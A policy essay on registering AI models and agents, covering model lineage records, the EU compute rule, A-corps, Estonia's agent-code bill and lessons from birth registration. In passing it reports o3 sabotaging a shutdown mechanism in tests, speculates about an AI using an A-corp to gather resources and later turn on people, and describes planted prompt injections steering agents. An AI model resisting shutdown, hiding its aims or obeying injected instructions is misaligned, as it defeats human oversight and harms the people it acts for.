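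Entries can also look complete but be wrong. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 cases in which a derivative had a recorded licence and parent, and in 15 percent its licence differed from the parent's. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the licence terms too. Derivatives of Gemma models that changed licence most often took a permissive one, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, that lacks Gemma's restrictions. Many of these uploaders probably never read the original terms, but a registry that copied the licences they listed would record permissions they had no right to give.

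Dates are unreliable too, because Hugging Face began logging creation dates in March 2022 and gave every older model the date 2 March 2022. Some relationships between models are not recorded. Alibaba released several sizes of its Qwen 1.5 model as separate originals, so Laufer and colleagues had to treat them as unrelated families.

### The one-third rule

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion. If training the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A company that fine-tuned the model with 6 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the original amount, would be far below it.

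The EU wrote the rule to allocate duties, but a registry could use it to decide which derivatives need an entry. That would keep hobbyists and most businesses off the list. A modifier can usually work out its own compute, but the original developer's figure is harder to get because many companies don't publish it. Where the modifier can't know or estimate that figure, the guidelines use a third of a fixed legal threshold instead.

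The rule measures compute, though, which is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. Fine-tuning on insecure code led one model to suggest a hitman, yet it takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. Averaging two models takes almost none. The threshold also rises with the size of the parent model, so a modification of a very large model can fall below it while one that uses less compute on a small model exceeds it. On a plain reading, if three companies in turn each added a fifth of the original compute, they would together have added three-fifths, but none would become a provider.

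It is also unclear what counts as training compute, the quantity that the rule compares. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether it includes the operations that a developer uses to generate artificial training data, or those lost when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after release, its training compute might include every operation it ever performs. Two regulators could easily answer these questions differently, and the same fine-tune could then count as a new model in one place and an existing model in another.

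### Counting agents

It can be unclear how many agents took part in a task, even after it is finished. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with an invented story set in 2030. A phone app offers to speed up a slow home network, and the owner taps "Yes". The app's agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult an OpenAI model. A group of small agents built on Qwen tests the router and looks for nearby connections, while Amazon's Alexa, which runs the house, coordinates with them all.

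Three months later two FBI agents knock on the door. The network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist. One Claude agent with an unfamiliar build number approved the routing, and nobody will say who it belonged to.

An investigator could count eighteen Claudes or one. She could also count the whole collection as a single actor because it was doing a single job, or split it by the company that made each model. Arbel and colleagues think the right count depends on why she is counting, and they distinguish two purposes.

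Thin identity ties each act of an AI to a human who can answer for it. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. For thin identity, it doesn't matter whether there were eighteen Claudes or one, provided they all lead back to the same person. But criminals will hide that link, and even careful users would rather not be traceable when something goes wrong. Starting a fresh instance is also far easier than stealing a human identity.

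Some legal scholars think thin identity is all the law needs. Jack Balkin, for example, argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause harm. Arbel and colleagues reply that the responsible human may be abroad, dead or penniless, and that even one who can pay may have been unable to prevent the harm. They draw an analogy to a Walmart employee who commits a murder. The law can punish Walmart if it was careless in hiring him, but it also punishes the murderer, who was in the best position to prevent the crime.

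Punishing an AI would require what one paper calls thick identity, which means sorting AIs into distinct, lasting agents, each with its own coherent goals. The paper explains why with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them benefits, one can serve the sentence while the other carries on, so the law has to punish both. Whether two AIs count as one agent or two would likewise depend on whether they share goals.

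Nobody can reliably observe which AI systems make up a single agent. Copies of one model may cooperate or compete, and models from different companies may work as a unit. An agent can keep its name while its developer replaces its weights, instructions and memory piece by piece. Researchers can read little about an agent's goals from its weights, so they have to infer them from its behaviour, but two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

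Some experimental evidence suggests that the boundaries affect how models behave. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held the only copy of them. This suggests that at least some models treat the existence of another copy as relevant to their own survival, but it falls well short of a method for counting agents.

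A more basic objection is that an AI is software and has no goals that a fine could frustrate. Arbel and colleagues answer that they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour, and that an agent that changes its plan when a tool is slow or expensive will also do so when a fine makes one option costly. This seems right for agents that learn about the fine and plan far enough ahead to take it into account, but it is much less clear for an agent that exists for four minutes.

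### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law count a kind of company instead of AIs. An "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, would be a legal person that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are.

The owner would give a managing AI a cryptographic key, and any act signed with that key would legally be the A-corp's. The manager could issue keys with narrower permissions to other agents. One of the seventeen Claudes might be able to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A national registry would list each A-corp's owners and public keys. A bank or shop could check a signature against it in a fraction of a second, without needing to know how many AIs were behind the signature or whether they had changed since the day before.

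This solves the problem of missing boundaries by creating them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes persons the law recognises, such as human beings, from persons the law creates, such as companies. A human being exists before registration, whereas an A-corp would begin when somebody filed the papers and end when somebody dissolved it, so the registry would have definite start and end dates to record. The paper also considers whether some future AI systems should count as persons of the recognised kind, but only "suitably individuated" ones. A registrar would need a way to tell such systems apart before issuing the equivalent of a birth certificate.

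The A-corp looks like a workable solution to thin identity, because each signature leads to an entry and each entry leads to an owner. An owner could make that link harder to follow by creating thousands of A-corps, one for each task. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage that. This depends on the fee, and a fee low enough for everyone to use the registry might also be too low to prevent mass registration.

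They also favour limited liability, so an owner would normally lose no more than the money in the A-corp. Courts could make the owner pay more if the owner had deliberately underfunded the A-corp or used it for fraud. If the A-corp lacked money for any other reason, its victims would still go unpaid. Arbel and colleagues accept that the law may need to make owners liable for more.

Their claim about thick identity is more ambitious. An AI that controls an A-corp needs its money to buy the computing power it runs on. It will therefore give important keys only to agents that share its goals. If it chooses badly, those agents will spend the money on something else and the A-corp will go bankrupt. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those whose AIs share the same goals, and the law could then fine an A-corp and expect it to change its behaviour.

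Badly run human companies do fail, which offers some support for this, but they can take years to do so and often leave their creditors with the losses. Competition would also reward any coherent A-corp that made money, including one that had become good at not being caught. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, partly because he thinks criminals would get the most use out of them. An AI with hidden aims could also use its A-corp to gather resources legally and turn on people later. Arbel and colleagues reply that a court can seize wealth it can find, and that an AI with a legal way to prosper has less reason to rebel. Neither would help much once an A-corp was powerful enough to ignore the court.

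These doubts matter less for a registry, because the entry would still show who owned the A-corp even if the AIs inside it never became a coherent agent. But it would be a mistake to treat the number of A-corps as the number of agents.

### Registering the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would avoid most of these questions by making the large developer the unit of regulation. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare developers to banks. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run.

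Their main complaint about registering models is that developers make new models by adjusting and combining old ones, as the Hugging Face records illustrate, and also change the software around a model. Requiring a new filing after every small change would be unworkable, and a legal definition of an important change would probably be wrong. Under their approach, a developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in whatever it was training, storing or running. It would also report big decisions made between these reports, whether or not it described them as releasing a new model.

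A developer could try to split its spending among several companies to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with five to ten firms at the American frontier. They admit that, beyond making society better able to withstand attacks, they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier.

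New York's registry uses a model's training compute to help decide who must file, but the filing describes only the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such hybrids are worth considering, although the compute threshold has its own problems. Their approach is persuasive about who should have duties but weaker as a way of keeping records, because it leaves each developer to decide what to call a model. A buyer who wants to know whether two products contain the same model would have to rely on both companies using the name in the same way.

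### One model counted five ways

Suppose a company spends over $1 billion a year on research and publishes the weights of one base model. Smaller developers make 200 fine-tunes of it, 3 of which use more than a third of the base model's training compute. Ten thousand people each run an agent on one of these models. Together, the agents start a million instances a day, about a hundred per user.

| What gets an entry | Entries | What an official could look up | What the official would not find |
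|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer that spends over $1 billion | 1 | Whom to call about the base model | The makers of the fine-tunes, and the users |
| The base model, and derivatives past the one-third line | 4 | Who made the base and the three largest modifications | The other 197 fine-tunes |
| Every model | 201 | Who made each fine-tune, and from which parent | Who is running it |
| Each user's agent | 10,000 | Who answers for an agent | What the agent is made of, unless the entry names the model |
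| Each instance | 1 million a day | Which copy acted, and when | Who answers for it, unless the entry names the user |

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain phrase makes the base model ignore its safety training, and that the flaw has probably passed to its descendants. The official needs to warn everyone who has built on the model. She can reach only the developer and three others if the register has four entries, but she can reach them all if it has 201 and the makers reported the right parent. The Hugging Face evidence suggests that many wouldn't have done so unless the law required it.

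Suppose one user's agent places fraudulent orders, and it runs on one of the 197 small fine-tunes. The list of 201 models would help little, because thousands of people could have been using that fine-tune. The list of 10,000 would identify the user if the agent gave its true identifier and could prove it. If the user blames the fine-tune, the official has to go back to the list of models, which she can do only if the agent's entry names the model.

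The list of instances would show whether a particular copy placed the order, which the user may well dispute. But it would be an unusually large record for a government to keep. The Swedish Tax Agency sends other authorities about three million updates a year for the whole country, and this one family of models would generate as many entries in three days. The company whose computers run the instances is better placed to keep such a log, and an official could request the entries for the relevant hour after a complaint.

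## Linking an agent to a responsible person

A registry of agents can help a fraud victim only if the agent gives an identifier and can prove it is its own. Someone must then be able to trace the identifier to a person and find out what that person had allowed the agent to do. Estonia already does this for people who act on each other's behalf. Its government wants to do the same for software, and says no other country has yet given AI agents an official digital identity.

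### A number that anyone may know

Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code. The first digit stands for the holder's sex and century of birth, the next six give the date of birth, and the rest are a serial number and a check digit. The code of a woman born on 21 May 1968 starts with 4680521.

*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) compares Estonia's eleven-digit personal code to an address. The essay gives the personal views of Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government. State registries, banks, pharmacies and school portals all file a person's records under this code, so when one computer system queries another about someone, the code identifies the same person in both. Such systems exchange several billion queries a year over X-Road, the country's data exchange network, mostly with no human involved.

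An Estonian's personal code is no more secret than an address. It appears on invoices and class lists, and a stranger who learns it can't use it to log in or sign anything. That requires one of the holder's credentials (an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID), each of which has its own cryptographic keys and PINs. Estonians use these credentials to log in nearly 500 million times a year and to make more than 100 million legally binding signatures, about 70 per resident.

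In the United States, by contrast, many organizations have accepted knowledge of a Social Security number as evidence of identity, so a leaked number is useful to a thief. Ilves writes that Estonia has no meaningful identity theft of that kind. An Estonian number is useless without the credential, so a criminal has to target the credential instead, for example by tricking someone into typing a PIN.

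### Mandates

Estonia also keeps records of who may act for whom. When an accountant files a company's taxes, she logs in to the tax board's portal as herself and uses rights the company has granted her. Ilves counted at least 191 separate permissions he could give someone for tax and customs reporting alone. Similar arrangements let parents see their children's prescriptions and let adults manage the affairs of elderly parents. On a company's bank account, one employee might be able to view the balance, another to prepare payments, and only a board member to approve large ones.

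Each of these permissions is a mandate, a computer-readable record of who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. The person who grants it often signs it digitally. The mandate identifies people by their personal codes and companies by their registry codes. The tax board can therefore tell the accountant from her client, and see what the client has allowed her to do and when her authority ends.

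An AI agent that does the same work can't legally log in or sign, so it borrows its user's identity, as Stan (2026) explains in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs*, an assistant that books a flight or files a tax return may inherit its user's passwords, accounts and full access across services. The tax board's records would show only that the user had logged in. If the return were wrong, nobody could tell from those records whether she or her software had made the mistake.

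### The agent code, step by step

The plan is to give the software a number that can go in a mandate. Suppose a translator in Tartu called Mari wants an agent to prepare her income tax return. Under the design that Ilves described in August 2026, before the government had a bill, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Mari requests an agent code. She has to identify herself to do so, which ties the new number to a person whose identity the state has already checked.
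2. The state issues a number in the same format as a personal code but from a visibly distinct series. The working assumption was that these numbers would begin with 9. People's codes begin with 1 to 8, which is enough for everyone born before 2200, so a clerk or a computer could recognise an agent code from its first digit.
3. The state stores the number in a separate register, bound to Mari as its owner. The population register doesn't gain a resident.
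4. Mari grants a mandate to the agent code, just as she might grant one to an accountant.
5. The agent logs in to the tax board's portal under the agent code. The portal looks up the mandate, lets the agent prepare the return and refuses to let it submit one.
6. The mandate expires, or Mari withdraws it earlier.

The table of mandates would then contain two entries for Mari, if she also kept her accountant:

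| Who grants | Who receives | What the receiver may do | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mari (4680521…) | Her accountant (4…) | Prepare and submit Mari's tax return | 31 December 2027 |
| Mari (4680521…) | Mari's agent code (9…) | Prepare the return but not submit it | 30 April 2027 |

Sweden's coordination numbers also look different from ordinary personal identity numbers, but they go to people who are not on the population register, while an agent code would be a second number for someone already on it.

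Ilves calls the agent code a digital twin of its owner, though he isn't sure of the term, and stresses that it would not identify an agent. The owner could use it for one agent or many. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, another former government technology chief, who observed that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a single day. That person needs one separate identity to entrust to all of them.

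Giving an agent a code that identifies the person responsible for it avoids having to decide how many agents there are. A person could replace the model behind her agent every week and keep the same code. But if her tax agent and her shopping agent both used it, the code alone would not show which of them had placed an order. The code provides only thin identity, meaning that it identifies the responsible person but not the agent or its model, so it wouldn't help an official find the users of a faulty model.

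### From the announcement to a bill

In June 2026, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal for digital identities for AI agents from an advisory board on AI that he had set up. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), published on 17 June, promised a way for AI to act for people, companies or organisations within defined limits. An owner should be able to limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or making payments up to a certain amount. Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), from the public broadcaster's English service, ERR News, reported the same promises.

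The proposal did not include rights or personhood for agents, but some of the coverage went further. Ilves quotes a Bloomberg headline about legal rights for bots, and a former Estonian minister who wrote of the world's "first official non-human member of society". A code beginning with 9 would identify an agent without making it a member of society.

Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, took charge of the bill. She had previously run e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity, and in September she argued for registering agents in her piece *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026). The first plan would have let individuals and companies each register several agents. By late October the government had narrowed it so that at first only individuals could register, with one agent each, and the government would see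 how that worked before going further, according to *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), Daily Baltic's summary of ERR's reporting.

Ministries and others had only 12 days to respond to the consultation. *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), from Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia, reports that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had already criticised the bill by 19 October. The only government body to approve the draft by the deadline was the State Chancellery, which serves the prime minister and had published the June announcement.

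Estonia's cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November. Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026) reports that the bill would amend the Public Information Act, which governs the state's databases, to let people register a unique agent code. The stated purpose is to distinguish a person's acts from those of their AI agent, and to keep the agent's acts safe, controllable and tied to a particular person. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a publicity stunt. The bill still has to pass parliament, the Riigikogu.

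Limiting the register to individuals' agents makes it easier to manage, and a government can reasonably start small with something nobody has tried. But companies own most of the agents that deal with strangers on a large scale, such as those that sell tickets or handle insurance claims. If a person's agent bought a ticket from a company's agent, only the buyer's agent would be registered.

### Cybernetica's objections

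Cybernetica, an IT company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments on the October draft. It called the proposal incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, said adopting it in that form could be dangerous, and recommended that ministries refuse to approve it.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent also needs a way to prove its identity and a way to sign, both comparable in strength to an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. If agents had weaker protection and their users gave them wide powers, he said, the whole system would become less secure.

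Like a personal code, an agent code should not give access to anything by itself, so something else must prove that the software presenting it is Mari's. Matching the security of an ID card will be hard. Mari keeps the card in her wallet and memorizes the PIN, but her agent would have to store its key on a computer connected to the internet, quite possibly one owned by a foreign company.

An attacker might be able to misuse an agent without stealing its key. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents take in emails, documents and web pages, any of which can contain instructions that an attacker has planted. An agent that obeyed such an instruction would log in with its genuine key and a valid mandate, and would pass every check. Only a narrow mandate limits the damage in that case, because strong authentication just limits who can use the agent code.

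Vahtras replied that the codes would not give AI agents identities of their own but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. That is a good answer to worries about legal personhood for software, but it doesn't resolve Ansper's objection. People can distinguish themselves from their machines only if the machines can't pass as them. A user like Mari who finds the agent code inconvenient can still type her own PIN on the agent's behalf, and the tax board would then think it was dealing with her.

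Public descriptions of the bill differ on what the code stands for, which makes Cybernetica's charge of contradiction easier to understand. If individuals may register one agent each, the code stands for an agent, and Mari must choose between her tax agent and her shopping agent. If the code only distinguishes Mari from her machines, as Vahtras's reply implies and Kotka recommended, she could use one code for any number of agents. The law needs to specify which is meant, because under the second reading "one agent each" would limit only the number of codes.

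#### What the other side has to check

A mandate is only useful if the bank or tax office receiving it can read it. The State Information System Authority (RIA), which runs much of Estonia's digital infrastructure, has a project on how institutions verify an agent's authority. It is separate from the agent code, which concerns how a person gives an agent that authority. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes the project, which has a budget of 1 million euros and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. Estonia already has a system for checking mandates between people, called Pääsuke, and one of the project's tasks is to find out how much of the existing infrastructure will work for agents.

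The authority wants services to require separate permissions for reading information, taking an action, and approving or signing something. Mari's agent might read her income records and fill in the form, but the law might still require Mari to sign it. Her permission for the agent to do the task doesn't determine whether the agent's signature would be legally valid.

"Kratt Nation", a paper by an Estonian working group, goes further. It argues that the systems that receive an agent's actions should enforce its limits, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system*. If Mari allows payments up to 200 euros, her bank should refuse one of 250, however the agent interprets its instructions. This seems right, and it also leaves a record with the bank, which has no reason to protect the agent's reputation.

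If parliament passes the bill soon, people could hold agent codes well before the project has worked out how services should check them. Opening the register may be the quicker step, as it was with Norway's register of employees.

### What other designs tie together

The Estonian code starts from a person and adds software, but most other proposals for identifying agents start elsewhere. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) starts from a single instance, such as one chat session with a model. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the ID to find out, for example, whether it has a safety certificate and whom to contact if it needs to be shut down. The company that deploys the system would issue the ID, so the scheme could work without a state register. It would need enormous numbers of IDs, though most of the information behind them would be the same for every instance of a system.

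Hadfield proposes that governments register agents publicly, as they register companies, so that anyone with a complaint has an address for serving legal papers. Under this design a stranger looks up the agent itself, whereas Estonia's design treats the agent as an extension of its owner. The A-corp is a more elaborate version of Hadfield's idea, in which a real company stands in for the agents.

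In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has drafted an AI AGENT Act that would set up a registry of trusted agents. The registry would be most useful before a transaction, when a shop could check it to decide whether to deal with an agent, as it might look for an accreditation mark. It would help after something went wrong only if the agent's entry also named the person responsible for it.

Companies have meanwhile built directories of their own, and these are already in use:

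- The MCP Registry lists servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI systems to tools and data. To list a server under a name, a publisher must show that it controls the matching web domain or account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
- A2A Agent Cards belong to Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced so that agents from different companies could work together. A card is a file that an agent's operator publishes, giving the agent's name, skills and web address. It can also name the organisation behind the agent.
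- Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives an agent an account in its employer's own directory, alongside the accounts of the staff. The employer can set what the agent may open and record a human sponsor who is accountable for it.

| Design | What the record identifies | What the record ties it to |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | The machine side of one person | That person's personal code, and mandates |
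| Chan and colleagues' IDs | An instance | Information about the system and whom to contact |
| Hadfield's public register | An agent | An address for legal papers |
| Warner's draft | An agent | A place on a list of trusted agents |
| MCP Registry | A tool server | A web domain or a GitHub account |
| A2A Agent Cards | An agent | A web address, skills and sometimes an organisation |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An agent inside one organisation | Access rights and a human sponsor |

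The private directories mainly help software find other software and log in to it. They need no government approval and work across borders. A web domain is a weak link to a person because its owner may have registered it under a false name or let it lapse. Agent directories also accumulate dead entries. Entra has the strongest link of the three, but normally only the employer can see it.

### When one agent hires another

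Suppose Mari also lets out a holiday cottage and asks her agent to fill it for July. Her agent hires a booking agent that a small company offers online. The booking agent takes 900 euros from Jonas, who lives in Hamburg, for a week when the cottage already has guests. It then sends the money to a fraudster in response to a fake invoice. Jonas arrives to find another family in the cottage. He has a bank statement and some messages from the booking agent.

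A court might hold the booking company, Mari, or both responsible. Jonas first needs to find them, and he wants to know whether Mari had authorised anyone to take payments for her.

Estonia's register would be of limited help to Jonas. He has dealt only with the booking agent, which would have no agent code because companies can't register under the narrowed plan. If the messages included Mari's agent code, an Estonian authority could trace it to her. Daily Baltic describes the register as a way for authorities to check on whose behalf an agent acts, so Jonas would probably have to complain to one of them first. The trace would identify Mari as the cottage's owner, but not the company whose software lost his money.

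The broader June plan could have done better. If companies had codes too, Mari's agent could have granted the booking company's agent its own mandate, with a scope such as "advertise the cottage, take no payments". Mari would have had to let her agent appoint others, a permission she might not want to give. Estonia's table of mandates could record it without any change to its columns.

The way agents delegate tasks today can produce false records, which is worse than leaving a gap. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that agents pass instructions and credentials along chains in which participants rarely verify each other cryptographically and hardly anyone assigns responsibility explicitly. If Mari's agent simply handed its credential to the booking agent, every record would show that Mari's own software had taken the money. Jonas would find her quickly but be misled about who had acted.

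With an ID of the kind Chan and colleagues propose, Jonas would start with the agent he met. The booking company would have attached the ID to that instance, so he could find out whom to contact and perhaps stop the agent before it took money from another family. He would find Mari only if the ID's records named the customer the instance was working for. Many customers would object to showing their names to every stranger, and an ID that did so would be useful for surveillance. A sensible compromise would be for the company to hold the name and release it to a court.

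Hadfield's register suits Jonas best if he wants to sue. He could look up the booking agent himself, send court papers to the listed address and have the court order the company to say who had hired it. Company registers don't list a firm's customers either, and lawsuits against firms still work. But an address doesn't show whether the company can pay. If the company had 50 euros in the bank, Jonas could sue it but would not recover his 900 euros, unless the law also required insurance or a deposit.

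With Warner's list of trusted agents, Jonas might have avoided the trip. If the booking agent had been missing from the list, he or his bank could have refused to pay. If it had been on the list, he would have learned mainly that someone had trusted it.

Each private directory would hold only part of the information Jonas needs. An Agent Card might name the booking company, but the company would have written the card itself. The MCP Registry might lead him to the publisher of a calendar tool that the booking agent had used, which would matter if a fault in the tool had caused the double booking. An Entra record might identify the employee who sponsored the booking agent, but Jonas couldn't see it. The company could consult it to find out what had happened, and a court could probably order the company to produce it.

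None of these records would reliably show Mari's agent hiring the booking agent, which is the link Jonas needs. Longer chains make such links harder to trace. Suppose each handover has a 90 percent chance of leaving a usable record, independently of the others. A chain of three handovers would then have a complete record 73 percent of the time, and a chain of ten only 35 percent. The more work agents delegate, the more it matters that the parties routinely record each handover, preferably as a signed mandate that both sides keep.

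Even a complete chain might not show who has to pay for a loss. ComplexDiscovery noted in June that the Estonian plan left open who bears the loss when an agent with its own ID causes one. Teige raises the related question of who authorised the action. A mandate can provide evidence of that, since it would show whether Mari had permitted payments, but legal rules are still needed to determine the consequences if the booking agent exceeded it.

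Jonas also lives in another country. According to an EU discussion paper cited in Euractiv's *Estonia to give digital identities to AI agents*, an agent's actions must be attributed to a natural or legal person, but in practice it isn't always clear which one. Member states opposed new rules, citing "regulatory fatigue". Euractiv suggests that they may not need any, because the EU is finishing digital identity wallets for people, with a version for businesses on the way. If those wallets could hold mandates for agents, Jonas's bank in Hamburg could check, before sending the 900 euros, whether anyone in Estonia had authorised the booking agent to collect the money.

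## Why people register, and why AI developers would

Estonia's bill would let Mari register an agent but wouldn't require her to. She will do it if the code saves her more trouble than it causes. Registrars depend on choices like hers even where registration is compulsory, because people tend to neglect a duty they find burdensome or pointless unless somebody checks.

### When filing is worth it

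A simple inequality describes the choice. Someone registers when

**cost < benefit + (chance of being caught × penalty)**

The drawbacks of registering are the fee, the time the form takes, and any unwelcome consequences of being listed. In fifteenth-century Florence, according to Salisbury, two-thirds of the people who answered a census refused to give their surnames, which would have made them easier to tax and conscript. The benefits are whatever a person or company gets from being listed, such as a school place or a customer.

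When a high count brings large benefits, people have a reason to inflate it. After independence, Nigeria's regions stood to gain political representation and public money from a high count. The 1962 census showed population growth over a decade of 70 percent in the south and 30 percent in the north. Northern politicians rejected the result, and the recount put northern growth at 84 percent.

Suppose the law requires a twelve-person AI company to register a model it trained to draft insurance claims. Filing would cost $10,000 in staff and lawyers' time. No customer has ever asked about the registry, so the company sees no benefit in registering. The registrar has few inspectors, and the company puts its chance of being caught at 2 percent. The fine is $50,000, so the expected penalty is $1,000, and the company doesn't file because that is less than the cost of filing.

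| What the government changes | Term that moves | Cost | Benefit + expected penalty | Does the company file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $10,000 | $0 + 2% × $50,000 = $1,000 | No |
| Shortens the form | Cost | $3,000 | $1,000 | No |
| Raises the fine fivefold | Penalty | $10,000 | 2% × $250,000 = $5,000 | No |
| Does both | Cost and penalty | $3,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Hires inspectors | Chance of being caught | $10,000 | 25% × $50,000 = $12,500 | Yes |
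| Makes buyers check, with $40,000 of profit at stake | Benefit | $10,000 | $40,000 + $1,000 = $41,000 | Yes |

The inequality leaves out the limit on what a company can pay. If the company owns only $100,000, a fine of $5 million will normally hurt it no more than a fine of $100,000. The inequality also assumes that the company has heard of the registry, which may well be false. Many people also obey laws without weighing the consequences. New York's fine of $1,000 a day would barely affect a large laboratory, but the laboratory has a reputation to protect and lawyers who routinely file forms.

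### England paid officials to find births

Parliament set up civil registration in England and Wales from July 1837 and gave the work to local registrars. Each registrar had to find out about every birth in his district and earned a fee for each one he entered. Parents had to answer his questions, but they didn't have to go to him. Parliament didn't make parents responsible for reporting births until 1874, when it set a 42-day deadline and a penalty of up to 40 shillings.

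Until then parents had almost no reason to register a birth. Few needed a certificate, since a baptism entry would usually do as proof of age, and they risked little by not registering. The burden of registering was also small, although from 1853 the registrar had to tell them to have the baby vaccinated, which some parents strongly opposed.

Demographers have since estimated how many births the registrars missed, mainly by comparing the registers with the number of young children in each census. The estimates depend on how they allow for children who died before the census and for children the census also missed. Registrars missed roughly 7 or 8 percent of births in the 1840s and perhaps 2 percent in the 1860s. Most of the gap therefore closed before parents faced any penalty, though the 1874 Act probably helped close the rest.

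An AI registrar could copy this cheaply for the largest models. A new frontier model is much easier to notice than a birth because its developer advertises it, so a few officials who read release announcements and wrote to developers would catch most of them. Paying those officials per entry would be a mistake, since a few English registrars invented births to earn the fee.

### In America, employers and schools wanted proof

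The United States had no national system of birth registration, so the Census Bureau set up a "birth registration area" that states were supposed to join only once they were registering at least 90 percent of their births. The area opened in 1915 with ten states and the District of Columbia, and Texas completed it in 1933.

In 1940 the Bureau tested this by having census takers fill in a card for each baby born in the four months before census day. Clerks then searched for matching birth certificates and found them for about 92.5 percent of the babies. The figure was about 94 percent for white babies and 82 percent for others, and it was much higher for hospital births than for home births. Several southern states were well below the 90 percent they had needed for entry. These figures are probably a little high, since the registrar may well have also missed families that the census takers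 never found.

State laws required the doctor or midwife to file the birth certificate, but parents had a reason to make sure it was filed because other people had begun to ask for it. Schools wanted proof of age at entry. When Congress restricted child labour in 1916, federal rules ranked a birth certificate first among acceptable proofs of age, ahead of baptism records and family Bibles. Employers had their own reason to ask for proof, since keeping a valid age certificate on file protected them if a child turned out to be too young. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918, but the states had their own age limits.

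Social Security, which Congress created in 1935, paid pensions from the age of 65. People born in the 1870s, whose parents had seen no need for a birth certificate, now wanted one to prove their age. During the Second World War, defence factories asked workers to prove their citizenship. States responded by issuing delayed birth certificates based on old Bibles, school records and testimony from people who remembered the birth.

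A second test in 1950 found certificates for about 98 percent of babies. Demand for the document does not fully explain the high rate, because many more mothers were by then giving birth in hospitals, where staff did the paperwork. The pension shows why a benefit may not persuade anyone at the time, since the parents had to register the birth and the child collected the money 65 years later.

### Parents who don't know how

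Worldwide, parents have registered 77 percent of children under five and 71 percent of infants under one, according to UNICEF's *The Right Start in Life* (2024). About 150 million children under five remain unregistered, 90 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Another 55 million are registered, according to their parents, but have no certificate. The lower rate among infants suggests that some parents wait to register a child until they need the certificate.

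In 51 countries with data, 53 percent of the mothers and other caregivers of unregistered children say they don't know how to register a birth, so they never weigh the costs and benefits of doing it. The surveys are imperfect, partly because some parents think that telling a village chief or a church counts as registration. Something else must be stopping the 47 percent who do know how. Money is an obvious possible reason. In sub-Saharan Africa, children in the poorest fifth of households are half as likely to be registered as children in the richest fifth. Even where registration is free, the trip to the office may mean losing a day's work.

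UNICEF tells the story of Rehema, a Tanzanian mother of seven. Her eldest child has a birth certificate because a college required one. She couldn't afford the fees for the others, and registering them wasn't a priority while the family was short of money. Then she saw a poster at her health centre for a free registration event, where she registered two of the younger children.

Tanzania has since made registration easier for families like hers. Parents on the mainland can register a baby at a local clinic during a vaccination visit, and the number of places that register births rose from 97 in 2013 to 11,376 in 2024. The share of children under five who were registered rose from 26 percent in 2016 to over 60 percent in 2022.

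UNICEF sometimes gives similar arrangements elsewhere too much credit. It says a 2018 agreement requiring health officials to register births in public facilities played a pivotal role in raising registration in Sierra Leone. But registration there had already risen from just over 50 percent in 2008 to nearly 80 percent in 2010, and it reached 90 percent in 2019.

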